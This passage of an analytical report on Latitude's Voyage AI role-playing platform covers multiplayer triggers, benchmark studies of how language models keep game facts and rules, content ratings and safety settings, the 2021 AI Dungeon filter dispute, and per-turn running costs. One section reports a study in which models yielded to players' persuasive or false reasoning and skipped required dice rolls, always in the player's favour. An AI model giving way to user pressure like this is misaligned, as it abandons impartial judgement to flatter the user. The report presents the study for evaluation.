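It is also unclear what happens to an absent player's character. Suppose the character stays in the party with 15 health, and the creator has written a trigger that makes the false fishermen close in whenever a player's health is below 20. The absent character could keep setting off the trigger, so the fishermen would close in on everyone else until the character recovered. This wouldn't happen if the engine removes absent players from the party.

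### Several actions, one record

A shared game needs a single account of what happened. If two players reach for the same lantern, they can't both end up with it. The engine could process their actions one at a time, so the first player gets the lantern and the second has to ask for it. Or it could collect both actions and have the Narrator write one scene, and a model would then work out from the prose who has the lantern.

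VoyageWiki describes a turn in which the classifier reads one player's input before the Narrator writes. This is consistent with the engine taking actions one at a time, but the wiki may be describing a game with only one player. It doesn't explain how the engine orders or combines the actions of a group.

The choice affects more than lanterns, because so many rules count turns. With eight players, the difference would be large:

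| Rule | If each player's action is a turn | If all eight act in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| The 10-point bonus in the first 50 turns | Lasts about 6 actions per player | Lasts about 50 actions per player |
| A quest offer that expires after three turns | Only three players act before it expires | Everyone acts three times |
| A dying character whom others can save only in the first turn | One player can try | All eight can try |

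A creator who has tested a world alone could therefore find that it plays quite differently with a full group.

Another problem is that triggers can check where the party is, but not where one member is. If one player types "I set off for Truro" while another types "I stay and guard the boat", the Narrator can describe them going separate ways, but a location trigger would still register a single location for the whole party.

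Triggers also move the whole party. If a creator's trigger sends the party to Pennick Cove, the engine updates the region and realm and puts everyone in the first area listed for the village, which is the harbour. The wiki's contributors learned this from testing rather than from formal documentation. So if one player touches the alien craft and a trigger moves the party to the Salt Plain, a friend the Narrator last described as praying in the chapel goes too.

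### When one player qualifies, everyone gets the result

When one member meets a trigger's condition, everyone gets the effect. This can produce odd results, because the creator can't limit the effect to one person.

Suppose four level-10 characters are fighting on the quay. With the wiki's sample settings, each has a maximum of 180 health. One has fallen to 15, and the creator has written a trigger to rescue anyone below 20. The creator could have the trigger add 35 health or set health to 50. In a solo game, both would take this character from 15 to 50. In a group, the results are very different:

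| Character | Health before | After adding 35 | After setting health to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Fisherman | 60 | 95 | 50 |
| Surgeon | 110 | 145 | 50 |
| Customs officer | 140 | 175 | 50 |
| **Total** | **325** | **465** | **200** |

Adding health is too generous, since when one person is badly hurt, the other three are healed too. Setting it is worse, because the smuggler gains 35 points but the fisherman loses 10, the surgeon 60 and the customs officer 90. The rescue leaves the party with 125 fewer points in total, and the Narrator may have no explanation for the new injuries.

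This fault may be uncommon, because the contributors report that creators rarely use resource conditions in triggers. Most worlds instead handle low health or stamina through written instructions to a model. These instructions are less reliable, but they can refer to the person who is hurt.

Traits could cause more trouble. Suppose a trigger awards a trait called Master Mariner, with a bonus to seamanship, when a player reaches level 10. As soon as one player reaches that level, everyone gets the trait, including a guest who joined five minutes ago. If the guest has no seamanship skill, the engine creates one so that the bonus can take effect.

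A player who joins later may not get the trait. If the trigger fires only once, on turn 50, it gives the trait to a player who joined on turn 49 but not to one who joins on turn 51, even if that player soon reaches level 10. The creator could let the trigger fire again, but would then need to add a condition that stops it repeating for the whole party on every turn.

Using the wrong operation can also erase characters' backgrounds. Adding a trait keeps a character's other traits, while setting a trait replaces them all. If the creator sets a "cursed" trait, intending to mark only one player, the smuggler, the surgeon and the customs officer all become cursed and lose their professions.

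Conditions that check for a missing trait are harder to interpret. Under the general rule, one matching member is enough, so a party with one customs officer and one smuggler would meet both a condition that requires the Customs Officer trait and one that requires its absence. Suppose one trigger makes the customs house clerk salute a party with the trait, and another makes him bar the door to a party without it. Both could fire on the same turn, and the Narrator would have to write a clerk who salutes the party while refusing to let it in. The contributors don't give an example of a missing-trait condition in a mixed party, so creators would need to test this.

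Conditions in plain language have a similar ambiguity. If a creator asks whether "the player has shown mercy to a false fisherman", and one player spares him just before another kills him, a model has to decide which of them is "the player". The creator can avoid this by asking whether any member of the party has shown mercy, or whether the fisherman is still alive and free. The second question is usually better for a shared game, because the fisherman's fate is the same for every player.

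## How well the system keeps its facts straight

The World Engine helps only if its stored facts are right and the Narrator sticks to them. Latitude's April release gives no error rate for either. It does include a statistic about early users' opinions, and press coverage added two about how much they played:

| Figure | Source | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 60% of early users call Voyage revolutionary | Latitude | Opinion | The number of people, the question and the other possible answers |
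| Over 160,000 AI-generated characters met | Outlook Respawn | Amount of content | The number of players, the period, and how often anyone met a character twice |
| Nearly 3,000 choices by the average player | Outlook Respawn | Activity | The type of average, the period, and how many people stopped playing |

None of these is a measure of consistency, since a player can call a game revolutionary even if it sometimes forgets their name. The early users were also unusually keen, since Latitude had hand-picked some and others had joined a waiting list or used an invite code.

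If the engine lost Loveday's record and the Narrator replaced her with a new rope seller, that fault would add one to the number of characters Voyage has generated.

The number of choices is better evidence that people enjoy the game than that the system keeps its facts straight. At one minute per choice, 3,000 choices would take 50 hours. But if 3,000 is a mean, it could come from nine players who made 300 choices each and one who made 27,300. Players may also have spread their choices over dozens of short games, in which the system has little to remember.

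Besides, people will happily play an incoherent game, as they did with the first version of AI Dungeon.

As of early December 2026, no independent test of Voyage's consistency appears to exist, though a small one would be easy to miss. The best evidence is research on other systems, which shows what language models get wrong when they run a game and which of those mistakes a system could prevent by storing facts.

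### When a language model keeps the record

Much of this research began with Dungeons & Dragons. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes collections of online sessions, including FIREBALL (2023). Researchers use them to study how a model can turn a player's words into game commands, or a game's state into narration. Most of the recorded actions are plain combat orders, so they reveal little about unusual actions, such as offering a troll a cupcake.

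*RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests the arrangement that Latitude wants to avoid, in which the language model is also the game engine. Its games have numerical values, such as an NPC's trust in the player, and events with exact conditions and effects. In each round, the model lists the events that happen, writes a short scene with three possible actions, and gives the new values. A simulated player picks one of the actions at random.

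Ordinary software then checks the model's work. Suppose Loveday may share a secret only if her trust is at least 5, and sharing it raises her trust by 1. If the model has her share it when her trust is 4, it has broken the event's condition. If she shares it at 5 and her trust stays at 5, the model has failed to update the value.

These are the results over ten rounds. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated how interesting the scenes were on a scale from 0 to 1.

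| Model running the game | Rounds without a rule error | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 76.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.4% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.7% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.4% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.2% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.7% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | 0.72 |

The model with the most interesting scenes made the most mistakes, but the human raters, who scored 20 of the games, found all eight models about equally interesting, at 0.80 to 0.86. In either case, a player can't tell from the quality of the prose how accurately a model keeps track of the facts.

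If errors in different rounds were independent, even the best model would complete ten rounds without an error only about 7% of the time. When the researchers extended GPT-4o's games from 10 rounds to 25, its share of error-free rounds fell only from 69.3% to 66.8%, so a larger context window would not have fixed most of the errors.

These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. But ordinary code can add 1 to a stored value without error, however long the game is. This is good evidence for Latitude's decision to do the arithmetic in code. That evidence doesn't cover the judgements Voyage still leaves to models, such as whether Loveday shared the secret at all.

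### Contradictions in longer stories

A player reads the story rather than the stored values. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's narration stays consistent with earlier events. They turned the plots of 100 films into interactive stories, each with about 17 starting facts and 12 plot rules, such as a rule that a betrayal must come after an alliance.

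One model narrated, and another played a difficult player who tried to skip ahead or do things the story didn't yet allow. After every reply, separate "auditor" models compared the narration with a ledger of facts. If they found no conflict, they added any new facts to the ledger. The run ended when a conflict was confirmed or when it reached 100 turns.

Many of the mistakes were simple. In *Alien*, the ledger listed Captain Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator described him standing in a doorway and didn't explain how he got there. In *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, an inflated raft was later described as deflated.

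The best narrator, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was still free of conflicts after 20 turns in 42% of the stories. The researchers also gave the smaller GPT-4o mini extra memory software, called HiAgent, and separately tried it with a cooperative player:

| Narrator | Player | Average turns | Contradicted a fact | Broke a plot rule | Ignored the player's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Difficult | 33 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
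| GPT-4o mini | Difficult | 22 | 60% | 26% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini with HiAgent | Difficult | 30 | 59% | 4% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | Cooperative | 46 | 56% | 9% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of runs, and one run could end with several kinds of conflict. The auditors for GPT-5.2 used a different model from the auditors for the other rows, so small differences between GPT-5.2's row and the others mean little.

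GPT-5.2 averaged about one factual contradiction every 82 turns, and GPT-4o mini matched that rate with the cooperative player. If that rate held for longer games, a player would meet about 12 contradictions in 1,000 turns. That may be tolerable in a casual adventure, but it falls far short of Latitude's promise that the AI "can't hallucinate them away".

HiAgent organises and condenses past events, which helped the narrator keep to the plot but hardly reduced factual contradictions. The narrator also ignored the player almost three times as often. Ma and colleagues suggest that condensing the story loses the details of what the player did. Voyage summarises past events too, so it could have the same weakness with anything it doesn't also store as a separate fact.

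What the study implies about Voyage depends on whether the narrator could see the ledger. The published procedure gives it only the story so far and the player's action, although the paper elsewhere describes an agent that maintains a ledger. If the narrator worked without one, its error rate is a baseline that Voyage should beat. If it had the ledger, the results are worse for Latitude, because they mean that models often contradict facts they have been given.

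The auditors seem reliable enough. The three auditing models found a factual conflict in 60% to 67% of GPT-4o mini's runs. Human experts reviewed 100 of the audit results and disputed only four.

A human author also narrated *Iron Man* against the difficult player and reached the end of the plot in 19 turns without a conflict. In a second session, a human narrator lasted all 100 turns. These sessions show that the task is possible, though they cover only one film. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns in the same story but completed only one of its 13 plot steps, and a narrator can avoid many contradictions by letting very little happen.

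### Players who argue with the rules

Latitude also claims that the World Engine is impartial. Chen and colleagues tested a small part of this in *Call of Cthulhu*, a horror game in which players mostly investigate. They asked 22 models whether an action needed a dice roll or should succeed without one. Three of those models wrote the 5,376 test cases, and experienced players checked them.

The researchers described each action in four ways. The examples below adapt their styles to Pennick Cove, and the last column shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the wrong decision:

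| Style | Player's wording | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | I try to climb the harbour wall. | 8.3% |
| Claimed expertise | As an old sailor, I easily climb the harbour wall. | 19.0% |
| False logic | The granite is rough, so I climb the wall without difficulty. | 43.1% |
| Missing risk | I hop over the harbour wall and land safely. | 14.3% |

GPT-5.4's mistakes all favoured the player. It let 21.2% of the actions that needed a roll succeed automatically, but never required a roll for a routine action. On average, the 22 models skipped 9.3% of necessary rolls.

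Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes than the older GPT-5, but its successor, GPT-5.5, made wrong decisions in 7.2% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made them in 3.1%.

Voyage should resist some of this because its engine draws the random card in code, so a player can't change a −40 to a 40 by arguing. But a model appears to judge how hard each task is, so a player who explains why a blow should be easy to land might gain an advantage before the engine draws a card.

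The study leaves out persuasion and intimidation because human game masters disagree about when those actions need a roll. This is a large gap, since Voyage relies heavily on conversation. The study also tests single decisions, and a model might give in to a player more often after an hour of arguing.

### Facts with no place in the record

An engine can protect only the facts it has a place to store. *STORY2GAME* (2025) describes a related problem. In games that combine a language model with an engine, the model may write actions and events that the engine can't carry out. The paper's approach is to have a model write the story first, then build an engine that can run it.

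Suppose a player in Pennick Cove stretches a rope across the quay to trip the false fishermen. Voyage can record that the player no longer has the rope, but the documented world state has no obvious field for a rope tied at ankle height. Unless a creator has prepared for it, the trap exists only in the story, its summaries and perhaps a retrieved memory. Two hundred turns later, the story might have the player walk across the quay as if the rope weren't there.

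Finding such details in a long text is still difficult. *MemGround* (2026) includes 409 questions about the logs of three tabletop campaigns. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, scored only 37, 55 and 62 on the three campaigns.

Even a stored fact is useless unless the engine selects it for the Narrator. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a research review, points out that retrieval works only if the player's goal has already been identified, which is the language model's job. For example, a player who picks up a lantern may want light or may want to set fire to Loveday's store. The brandy under her floor matters to the second plan, but a search for facts about lanterns might not find it.

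### What reviewers and players have reported

Journalists have published very little from their own play. *AI Dungeon maker Latitude unveils Voyage, a platform for creating AI-powered RPGs* describes a troll who ties up the reporter's character and starts complaining about his own marriage. The scene shows that Voyage can produce surprises. If the troll mentioned his wife again 300 turns later, that would be evidence of memory, but the article doesn't cover that much play.

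GamesBeat didn't report playing Voyage itself. It doubted whether such a game could compete with carefully made big-budget games, but didn't discuss how well Voyage keeps its facts straight.

Dated player reviews from after the August opening are hard to find, so there is little evidence on whether the public version is better than the beta. The most detailed list of faults, including the inventory and travel problems, is still the community wiki from June. Its contributors' reports are credible because they know the system well and often suggest fixes. But they are writing troubleshooting guides, so they concentrate on problems, and they don't record how often each one occurs.

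Favourable reviews also need care, because some may be promotional. Game Industry News' *Best AI Dungeon Masters for Solo Tabletop RPG Nights* (2026) warns that search results are full of companies recommending their own products. This guide is itself a contributed article with no named author.

An honest reviewer can also miss contradictions by playing too few turns. If one occurs every 82 turns on average, someone who plays 40 turns has about a 61% chance of seeing none. Complaints have the opposite bias, because players are more likely to post about a dead character reappearing than about 500 uneventful turns. The most useful reports would quote both conflicting passages and give the turn numbers, date and engine version.

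### A test of several hundred turns

A proper test would track about 20 known facts through long games in a small world. These could include the player's money, a wound, a debt, a dead villager and Loveday's opinion of the player. Triggers could set some of these facts on fixed turns, so that each session had the same changes. The test should use a single realm at first so that the known travel fault doesn't affect the results.

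A reasonable start would be 20 sessions of 300 turns, in which the tester returns to each fact after about 10, 50 and 250 turns. Some checks should be direct, such as asking Loveday who informed on her. Others should be indirect, such as asking her for rope, because a model that correctly answers a question about the betrayal may still write her replies as if it never happened when the conversation is about something else.

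The tester would need three records: what should have happened, what the engine stored, and what the Narrator wrote. Comparing only the stored facts with the narration would miss some errors. Suppose a player looks at a lantern in a shop but doesn't buy it:

| Stored inventory | Narration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No lantern | The player leaves without it | Correct |
| Lantern | The player leaves with it | The record is wrong, and the Narrator follows it |
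| No lantern | The player leaves with it | The Narrator contradicts a correct record |
| Lantern | The player leaves without it | The record is wrong, but the story is right |

A tester outside Latitude can read the stored facts, but the process is awkward. VoyageWiki lists tools in the separate chat that read and change the game. Their results reach the player through a language model, so the tester should compare them with the health bars and quest journal on the screen. Asking about a fact might also remind the Narrator of it, so the tester could leave these questions until the end in half of the sessions.

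The same tools allow a more demanding check. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests correcting a stored fact and seeing whether the dialogue changes to match. For example, the tester could reduce the player's purse from 50 coins to 10, then try to buy a coat for 15. The player could afford the coat according to the recent story, but not according to the record. If the shopkeeper hands over the coat, the Narrator is relying on the story instead of the record.

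To test impartiality, the player should sometimes make false claims, such as owning an enchanted sword. They could make the same claim both plainly and with a clever excuse, as in the *Call of Cthulhu* study, and count how often the system accepts each version.

A test of Voyage also needs a baseline. Testers could run the same script in AI Dungeon, but the two products may use different models, so a difference in results wouldn't prove that the engine caused it. Latitude could make a much better comparison by running the same Narrator with and without the stored facts. It could also read the world state directly and publish the results for each engine version.

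The number of sessions matters because serious errors may be rare. If the Narrator made one contradiction every 500 turns, a single 300-turn session would have about a 55% chance of containing none. Twenty sessions of that length would contain about 12 contradictions in total. A few games of 2,000 turns or more would then show whether the error rate rises with length, the part of Latitude's claim that short sessions can't test.

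Models could mark possible contradictions for two people to check without knowing which system produced each transcript. Unlike Ma and colleagues, the testers should let a game continue after a mistake, to see whether the engine recovers or the error spreads. They should also report how much happened in each session, so that a Narrator doesn't get a good score just because little happened.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), another survey, recommends combining counts of contradictions with studies of players' experience. Players could mark the mistakes that spoiled the game for them. A gull that changes colour and a drowned husband who is suddenly alive for no reason would each count as one contradiction, but only the husband's return would ruin Tamsin's quest.

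## What content is allowed and who checks it

A Voyage world can be gentle when its creator publishes it and gruesome an hour into play, because language models write most of the text after the player arrives. Latitude therefore has separate rules for what creators publish and what the models write:

| Layer | What it covers | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ratings | Published worlds and mods, cover images, comments, usernames and bios | Labels content by age and bars some of it | Creators, automatic checks and moderators |
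| AI safety settings | What the models write in a Save | Limits sexual, hateful, violent or upsetting text | The player |
| Walls Approach | Private and unlisted worlds and mods | Blocks content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children | An automatic filter |

### Ratings for published worlds

As of August 2026, every published world has one of three ratings under Latitude's guidelines. Worlds rated Everyone suit pre-teens and have a light tone and low stakes, like a PG film. Teen worlds, for ages 13 and up, can be suspenseful but keep a clear moral framework. Mature worlds, for ages 17 and up, can have dark themes, serious consequences and strong romantic tension.

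Latitude doesn't allow Unpublishable content, such as explicit sexual content, in a published world even in passing. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* are more permissive and include a fourth rating, Unrated, for explicit sex between consenting adults and for extreme gore. Voyage has no such rating, so it is unclear whether a creator could publish an extremely gory world as Mature.

AI Dungeon's list of Unpublishable content also includes hate speech, sexual content involving minors, sexual violence, the glorification of suicide, threats against real people, and plagiarism. Prejudice between fictional peoples, such as dwarves who hate elves, is acceptable. Voyage's list is probably similar, because the two sets of guidelines share much of their wording.

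A Voyage world's rating depends on its overall tone and themes, not on any single element. If Pennick Cove were mostly about befriending gulls and finding the missing fish, one sad scene about a drowned sailor shouldn't change its rating. In AI Dungeon, by contrast, any mention of a succubus means a scenario must be rated at least Mature.

But Voyage's guidelines state that a direct or indirect mention of higher-rated content automatically gives a world the higher rating. Taken literally, this overrides the rule about tone. Nearly the same sentence appears in AI Dungeon's guidelines, so it may have been carried over from there. Moderators settle unclear cases, and creators can dispute a decision by email.

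Mods can raise a rating too. If a creator adds a Mature mod to an Everyone world, the combined world is Mature. Comments can't exceed the rating of the world they appear under, and usernames can't exceed Teen.

Creators are responsible for choosing the right rating, and an automatic check runs before publication. In AI Dungeon, creators who think the software has made a mistake can request a human review, according to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*. AI Dungeon's moderators can change a rating and lock it, block publication, or temporarily stop someone from publishing. They can also ban people from the platform for serious or repeated violations.

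### How the software rates cover images

Latitude rates cover images more strictly than worlds, because a single element can determine an image's rating. Its software rates both the picture and any text inside it, then uses the higher rating.

The software ignores some kinds of visual content. Other kinds can raise the rating to Teen or Mature but no further, however prominent they are. Still others start at Teen when mild and rise to Mature as they become clearer or more graphic, and the most extreme versions are Unpublishable. The software also rates what a picture implies, so cropping or covering part of it may not lower the rating.

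The software scans captions, logos and speech bubbles for restricted words, each with its own severity. A painting of a quiet harbour might qualify as Everyone, but a word in its title that the software treats as Mature would make the whole image Mature. A harmless use of the word could have the same effect.

### A teenager in an Everyone-rated world

A world's rating doesn't limit what happens in play. Suppose a 14-year-old enters an Everyone-rated version of Pennick Cove, in which a lonely sea creature has been hiding the fish. The player picks a fight with a customs officer and types, "I hold him under the water until he stops moving." Only the Save's safety settings might prevent the Narrator from describing the drowning in detail.

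Latitude's guidelines for Voyage refer players to these settings without describing the levels. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes three levels for AI Dungeon, and Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* compares them with film ratings. If Voyage uses the same levels, the results might look like this (the last column is hypothetical):

| Setting | Similar film rating | Effect on sexual, hateful, violent or triggering content | What the player might read |
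|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | PG | Prevents it | The officer splutters, climbs out and shouts at the player |
| Moderate | PG-13 | Reduces and limits some of it | A dangerous struggle with little detail |
| Mature | R | Doesn't limit it | A graphic drowning |

Despite the word "prevents", Safe probably allows some violence. PG films often contain mild fights, and a literal ban would make much of Voyage's combat system useless.

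In AI Dungeon, an outside company called Hive scores the model's text for safety. If the text doesn't meet the player's chosen standard, the game gives a different reply or tells the player there was a problem. Latitude adopted Hive's system because players had come across uncomfortable material even with the older "Safe Mode" switched on. Latitude says Hive deletes the text immediately after scoring it and doesn't use it for training.

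AI Dungeon's content setting applies to the whole account and starts at Safe, according to Latitude's *Understanding AI Dungeon System Settings*, so a 14-year-old who never changes it should get the mildest version. But players can change the setting themselves, and to choose Mature they only have to confirm that they are at least 18. Latitude's instructions don't mention any proof of age. If none is required, the setting does little to stop children who want Mature content.

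A separate filter controls which published scenarios appear in AI Dungeon's search results, and it starts at Teen. Latitude keeps the two apart because some adults want to write explicit stories of their own without seeing other people's.

Latitude's guidelines describe the safety settings as a way to restrict "your Save", which suggests that in a multiplayer game the host's choice applies to everyone. If so, a teenager who normally plays on Safe could join a Mature game as a guest and read the same content as the adults in it.

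### Age limits, parental controls and store ratings

Outlook Respawn reported in April that Latitude promised parental controls and other measures to filter out inappropriate material on Voyage. The article doesn't explain how the controls work, including whether a parent can lock the safety setting. A control that a child can switch off would add little to the system described above.

Voyage's minimum age and app-store ratings are hard to confirm. An Apple App Store listing for Latitude's *AI Dungeon*, with a 2023 copyright date, rated the game 12+ for "infrequent/mild" suggestive themes, violence and horror. That rating may have changed, and Voyage's could be different.

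A store rating would give parents only limited information. Google says the ratings in its store describe how mature an app's content is, not whether the app is designed for users of a particular age. The developer and an international ratings body are responsible for them. One rating also has to cover every world in Voyage, however mild or dark.

Some other platforms use ratings to restrict entry by age. Meta doesn't let anyone under 18 find or enter virtual worlds rated 18+, and it may ask for identification. According to Roblox's *Safety by Age*, only users aged 18 and over who have passed an age check can open experiences labelled Restricted. A similar restriction in Voyage would keep a 14-year-old out of a Mature world, but it wouldn't help in the Everyone-rated Pennick Cove, where the violence comes from what the player types and how the model responds.

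### The AI Dungeon dispute of 2021

Latitude's policy of leaving private stories alone comes largely from a dispute with its players. In early 2021, AI Dungeon relied entirely on OpenAI for its language models. According to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children, and it started discussions with OpenAI. Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content* instead reports that OpenAI raised the concern. TechSpot also reported that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "This is not the future for AI that any of us want."

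OpenAI banned such content, and Latitude agreed with the ban. But Latitude says it had to either build its own filter very quickly or accept OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and ordinary fantasy violence. Latitude feared OpenAI would end its access. On 26 April, it began testing its own filter without warning players.

The filter was supposed to stop sexual content involving minors, but it also blocked harmless sentences. TechSpot gave the example "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", which the filter probably blocked because it mentions an age. Even players who accepted the ban had trouble writing ordinary stories.

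Many players were angrier about privacy. Latitude announced that it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that this especially upset people who had used the game for pornography. They had written those stories in private, and now a Latitude moderator could read one if the filter wrongly flagged it. The first version of the system also banned players automatically, sometimes by mistake.

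Players then found that the AI was producing some of the unsafe content itself. Latitude had trained its model on stories that included unsafe material. It removed the material and trained a new model, but OpenAI had also trained the underlying model on unsafe material. The AI therefore kept adding such content to people's stories, and Latitude banned some players for passages they hadn't written.

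Latitude stopped reading private stories for moderation in August 2021. It later apologised, changed its main AI supplier and adopted the Walls Approach, which restricts what the AI can write instead of punishing the player. Its later policies for AI Dungeon address most of what went wrong:

| Problem in 2021 | Later policy |
|---|---|
| Automatic bans, some of them mistaken | No flags, suspensions or bans for unpublished single-player content |
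| A filter that interrupted harmless stories | The AI prepares several replies, so the game can replace one that the filter blocks |
| Staff reading private stories | Staff read them only with the player's permission or when the player submits them as feedback |
| Dependence on OpenAI | A system that can use more than one AI supplier |

Voyage's guidelines confirm that Latitude doesn't moderate private and unlisted worlds made for personal use, and that the Walls Approach applies to those worlds. The guidelines don't repeat the other promises. Voyage uses Google's models for several tasks, so a change in Google's rules could still affect players.

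### How private a private story is

Latitude's help articles differ slightly on the privacy of AI Dungeon stories. According to one, humans never review cases in which the AI reaches a forbidden subject. According to another, a player who thinks the filter has made a mistake can press a button to continue, which sends the story for anonymous review. *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* helps reconcile the two, because it allows staff to read stories with permission. Pressing the button might count as permission, although a player who only wants to continue may not see it that way.

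Players can press the button and continue "like normal", so the wall doesn't necessarily stop them. Latitude doesn't explain what happens if the filter was right.

Other people can sometimes see "private" content. Latitude's *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?* explains that anyone with the link can open unlisted content, though it doesn't appear in searches. A creator could make an explicit Voyage world that Latitude would never allow them to publish, then share the link with hundreds of people. The exemption covers worlds "made for personal use", so Latitude may have grounds to act against a world shared that widely, but it would first have to find out about it.

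### Whether Latitude should moderate private fiction

The argument for leaving private fiction alone is strongest for an adult who plays alone. People have good reasons to write about murder, slavery and abuse, and AI Dungeon's own examples of Mature content include *Schindler's List* and *The Silence of the Lambs*. Software can easily misclassify a story about cruelty as one that approves of it. In 2021 such mistakes led to bans and let strangers read sexual fantasies that players hadn't shown to anyone. It is also hard to blame a player for a scene when a model wrote half of it.

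The model's role is also a reason for safeguards because, unlike a private notebook, the model adds to what the user writes. Screen Rant defended Latitude's efforts to stop AI Dungeon from putting offensive content into people's stories. Filtering the model's replies can do this without anyone reading the story, so this is a stronger argument for good safety settings than for human moderators.

The Walls Approach is harder to defend when a story is about a real person. AI Dungeon's rules wouldn't allow a player to publish a sexual story about a colleague. But the documented wall blocks only the sexual exploitation of children, so it wouldn't stop the player from writing the story in private or sending colleagues the link. Privacy also means no one at Latitude will notice if a player in distress keeps writing about suicide, although software could show a crisis line number without involving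 staff.

Children are the other difficult case, because the policy assumes that players can judge for themselves what they want to read. Latitude could require identification for the Mature setting, but it would then hold proof of identity for the players whose private stories are most sensitive. A parental lock would avoid this, since parents already know their child's age.

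## What Voyage costs to run and who pays

Voyage has to run language models every time a player acts, however minor the action, so a devoted player costs Latitude far more than one who gives up after ten minutes. An extra evening of *Skyrim* costs its developer almost nothing, because the developer paid for the writing before selling the game.

### An estimate of the cost of one turn

AI companies usually charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher price for the text it writes (output). To get the cost of a turn, add up its model calls:

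```text
cost of a turn = sum over all calls of
    (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)
```

The calculation below is an estimate, not Latitude's figure. It uses the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, as a stand-in for whatever mix of models Voyage runs. Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until 31 December 2026. The model calls are based on the tasks in VoyageWiki, and the token counts are assumptions.

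| Call in an eventful turn | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the action | 1,000 | 50 | 0.09 |
| Resolve the action | 3,000 | 100 | 0.26 |
| Choose what NPCs do | 4,000 | 150 | 0.36 |
| Write the scene | 12,000 | 300 | 1.01 |
| Update people and possessions | 4,000 | 200 | 0.38 |
| **Total** | **24,000** | **800** | **2.10** |

About 86% of this pays for reading. When the engine sends the Narrator only the relevant lore, it saves money as well as space.

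The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Version of the turn | Cost in cents |
|---|---|
| Only the classifier and the Narrator run | 1.1 |
| All five calls run | 2.1 |
| Each of the five calls also uses 1,000 thinking tokens | 4.0 |
| All five calls run at Google's prices from January 2027 | 4.2 |
| All five calls use Gemini 4 Argon | 11.2 |

Thinking tokens are text that a model generates while it works out an answer, and Google bills them as output. The January figure is higher because Google Cloud will double the current price, which it describes as introductory. Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens on Google Cloud's price list. At that price, few companies would use it for simple tasks such as deciding whether a player is walking to the chapel.

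Latitude may well pay less than 2.1 cents, since it can use caching and could run its own models or Gemma on rented processors. Pictures and voices would add to the cost.

A small competitor's prices offer a rough check. Legio Aeterna's *Pricing* lists 1,500 turns a month for $6.99 or 8,000 for $23.99, which is 0.47 or 0.30 cents per turn. At Google's current price, 0.47 cents would pay for a single call with about 4,700 tokens of input and 300 of output, which could be enough for a simple AI story game. Voyage is more expensive because it makes extra calls to keep its record accurate.

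Legio Aeterna's prices don't show its costs, though. It may lose money on subscribers who use every turn and make it back on those who don't play.

### What players pay

Latitude lets people play on Voyage's public servers for free and reserves private servers for subscribers. One membership covers both Voyage and AI Dungeon.

Latitude's membership guide lists prices for AI Dungeon but doesn't mention Voyage, so it leaves open which tiers include a private server and whether Voyage has limits of its own. If the shared membership keeps those prices, the monthly fees would cover roughly this many turns at the estimated cost:

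| Membership | Monthly price | Turns covered at 2.1 cents | Turns covered at 4.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | Free | 0 | 0 |
| Journey | $14.99 | 714 | 357 |
| Legend | $29.99 | 1,428 | 714 |
| Mythic | $49.99 | 2,380 | 1,190 |
| Ultimate | $99.99 | 4,761 | 2,381 |

These numbers are generous because they leave nothing for staff, storage or app-store fees. Someone who plays for an hour a day, at one turn a minute, takes 1,800 turns in a 30-day month. Those turns would cost Latitude $37.80, more than a Legend member pays. Either Latitude's real cost is well below the estimate, or the company relies on members who play much less.

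The same budget has to cover free players. If 1,000 of them each took 50 turns in a day, those turns would cost $1,050.

Multiplayer could make a private server expensive too. Suppose one Journey member hosts seven friends who pay nothing, and the engine treats each player's action as a separate turn. Each round would cost about 17 cents, so the group would use up the host's monthly fee after about 89 rounds. If the engine combined all eight actions into one turn, the fee would cover many more rounds.

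Subscriptions hide these differences from players, but Latitude has sometimes passed the cost on directly. Latitude's *What are Credits?* (2024) describes an earlier scheme in AI Dungeon, where members on the top two tiers could use GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and pay one credit per action for every 250 tokens of context. Using the maximum of 128,000 tokens, which Latitude called "absolutely absurd", cost over 500 credits per action. An Ultimate member now receives 5,200 credits a month, which would have paid for about ten such actions.

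AI Dungeon still charges credits for extra context on some models. Members receive a monthly bundle of credits, starting at 760 on Journey, which they can also spend on images. Journey and Legend come with a one-week trial, and people who subscribe for six or twelve months get a discount.

On The NFX Podcast, Walton agreed with the host that Latitude's approach is to keep adding value without raising the subscription fee. That works well while models get cheaper, but a price rise like Google's in January would make it harder if Voyage depends on the affected model.

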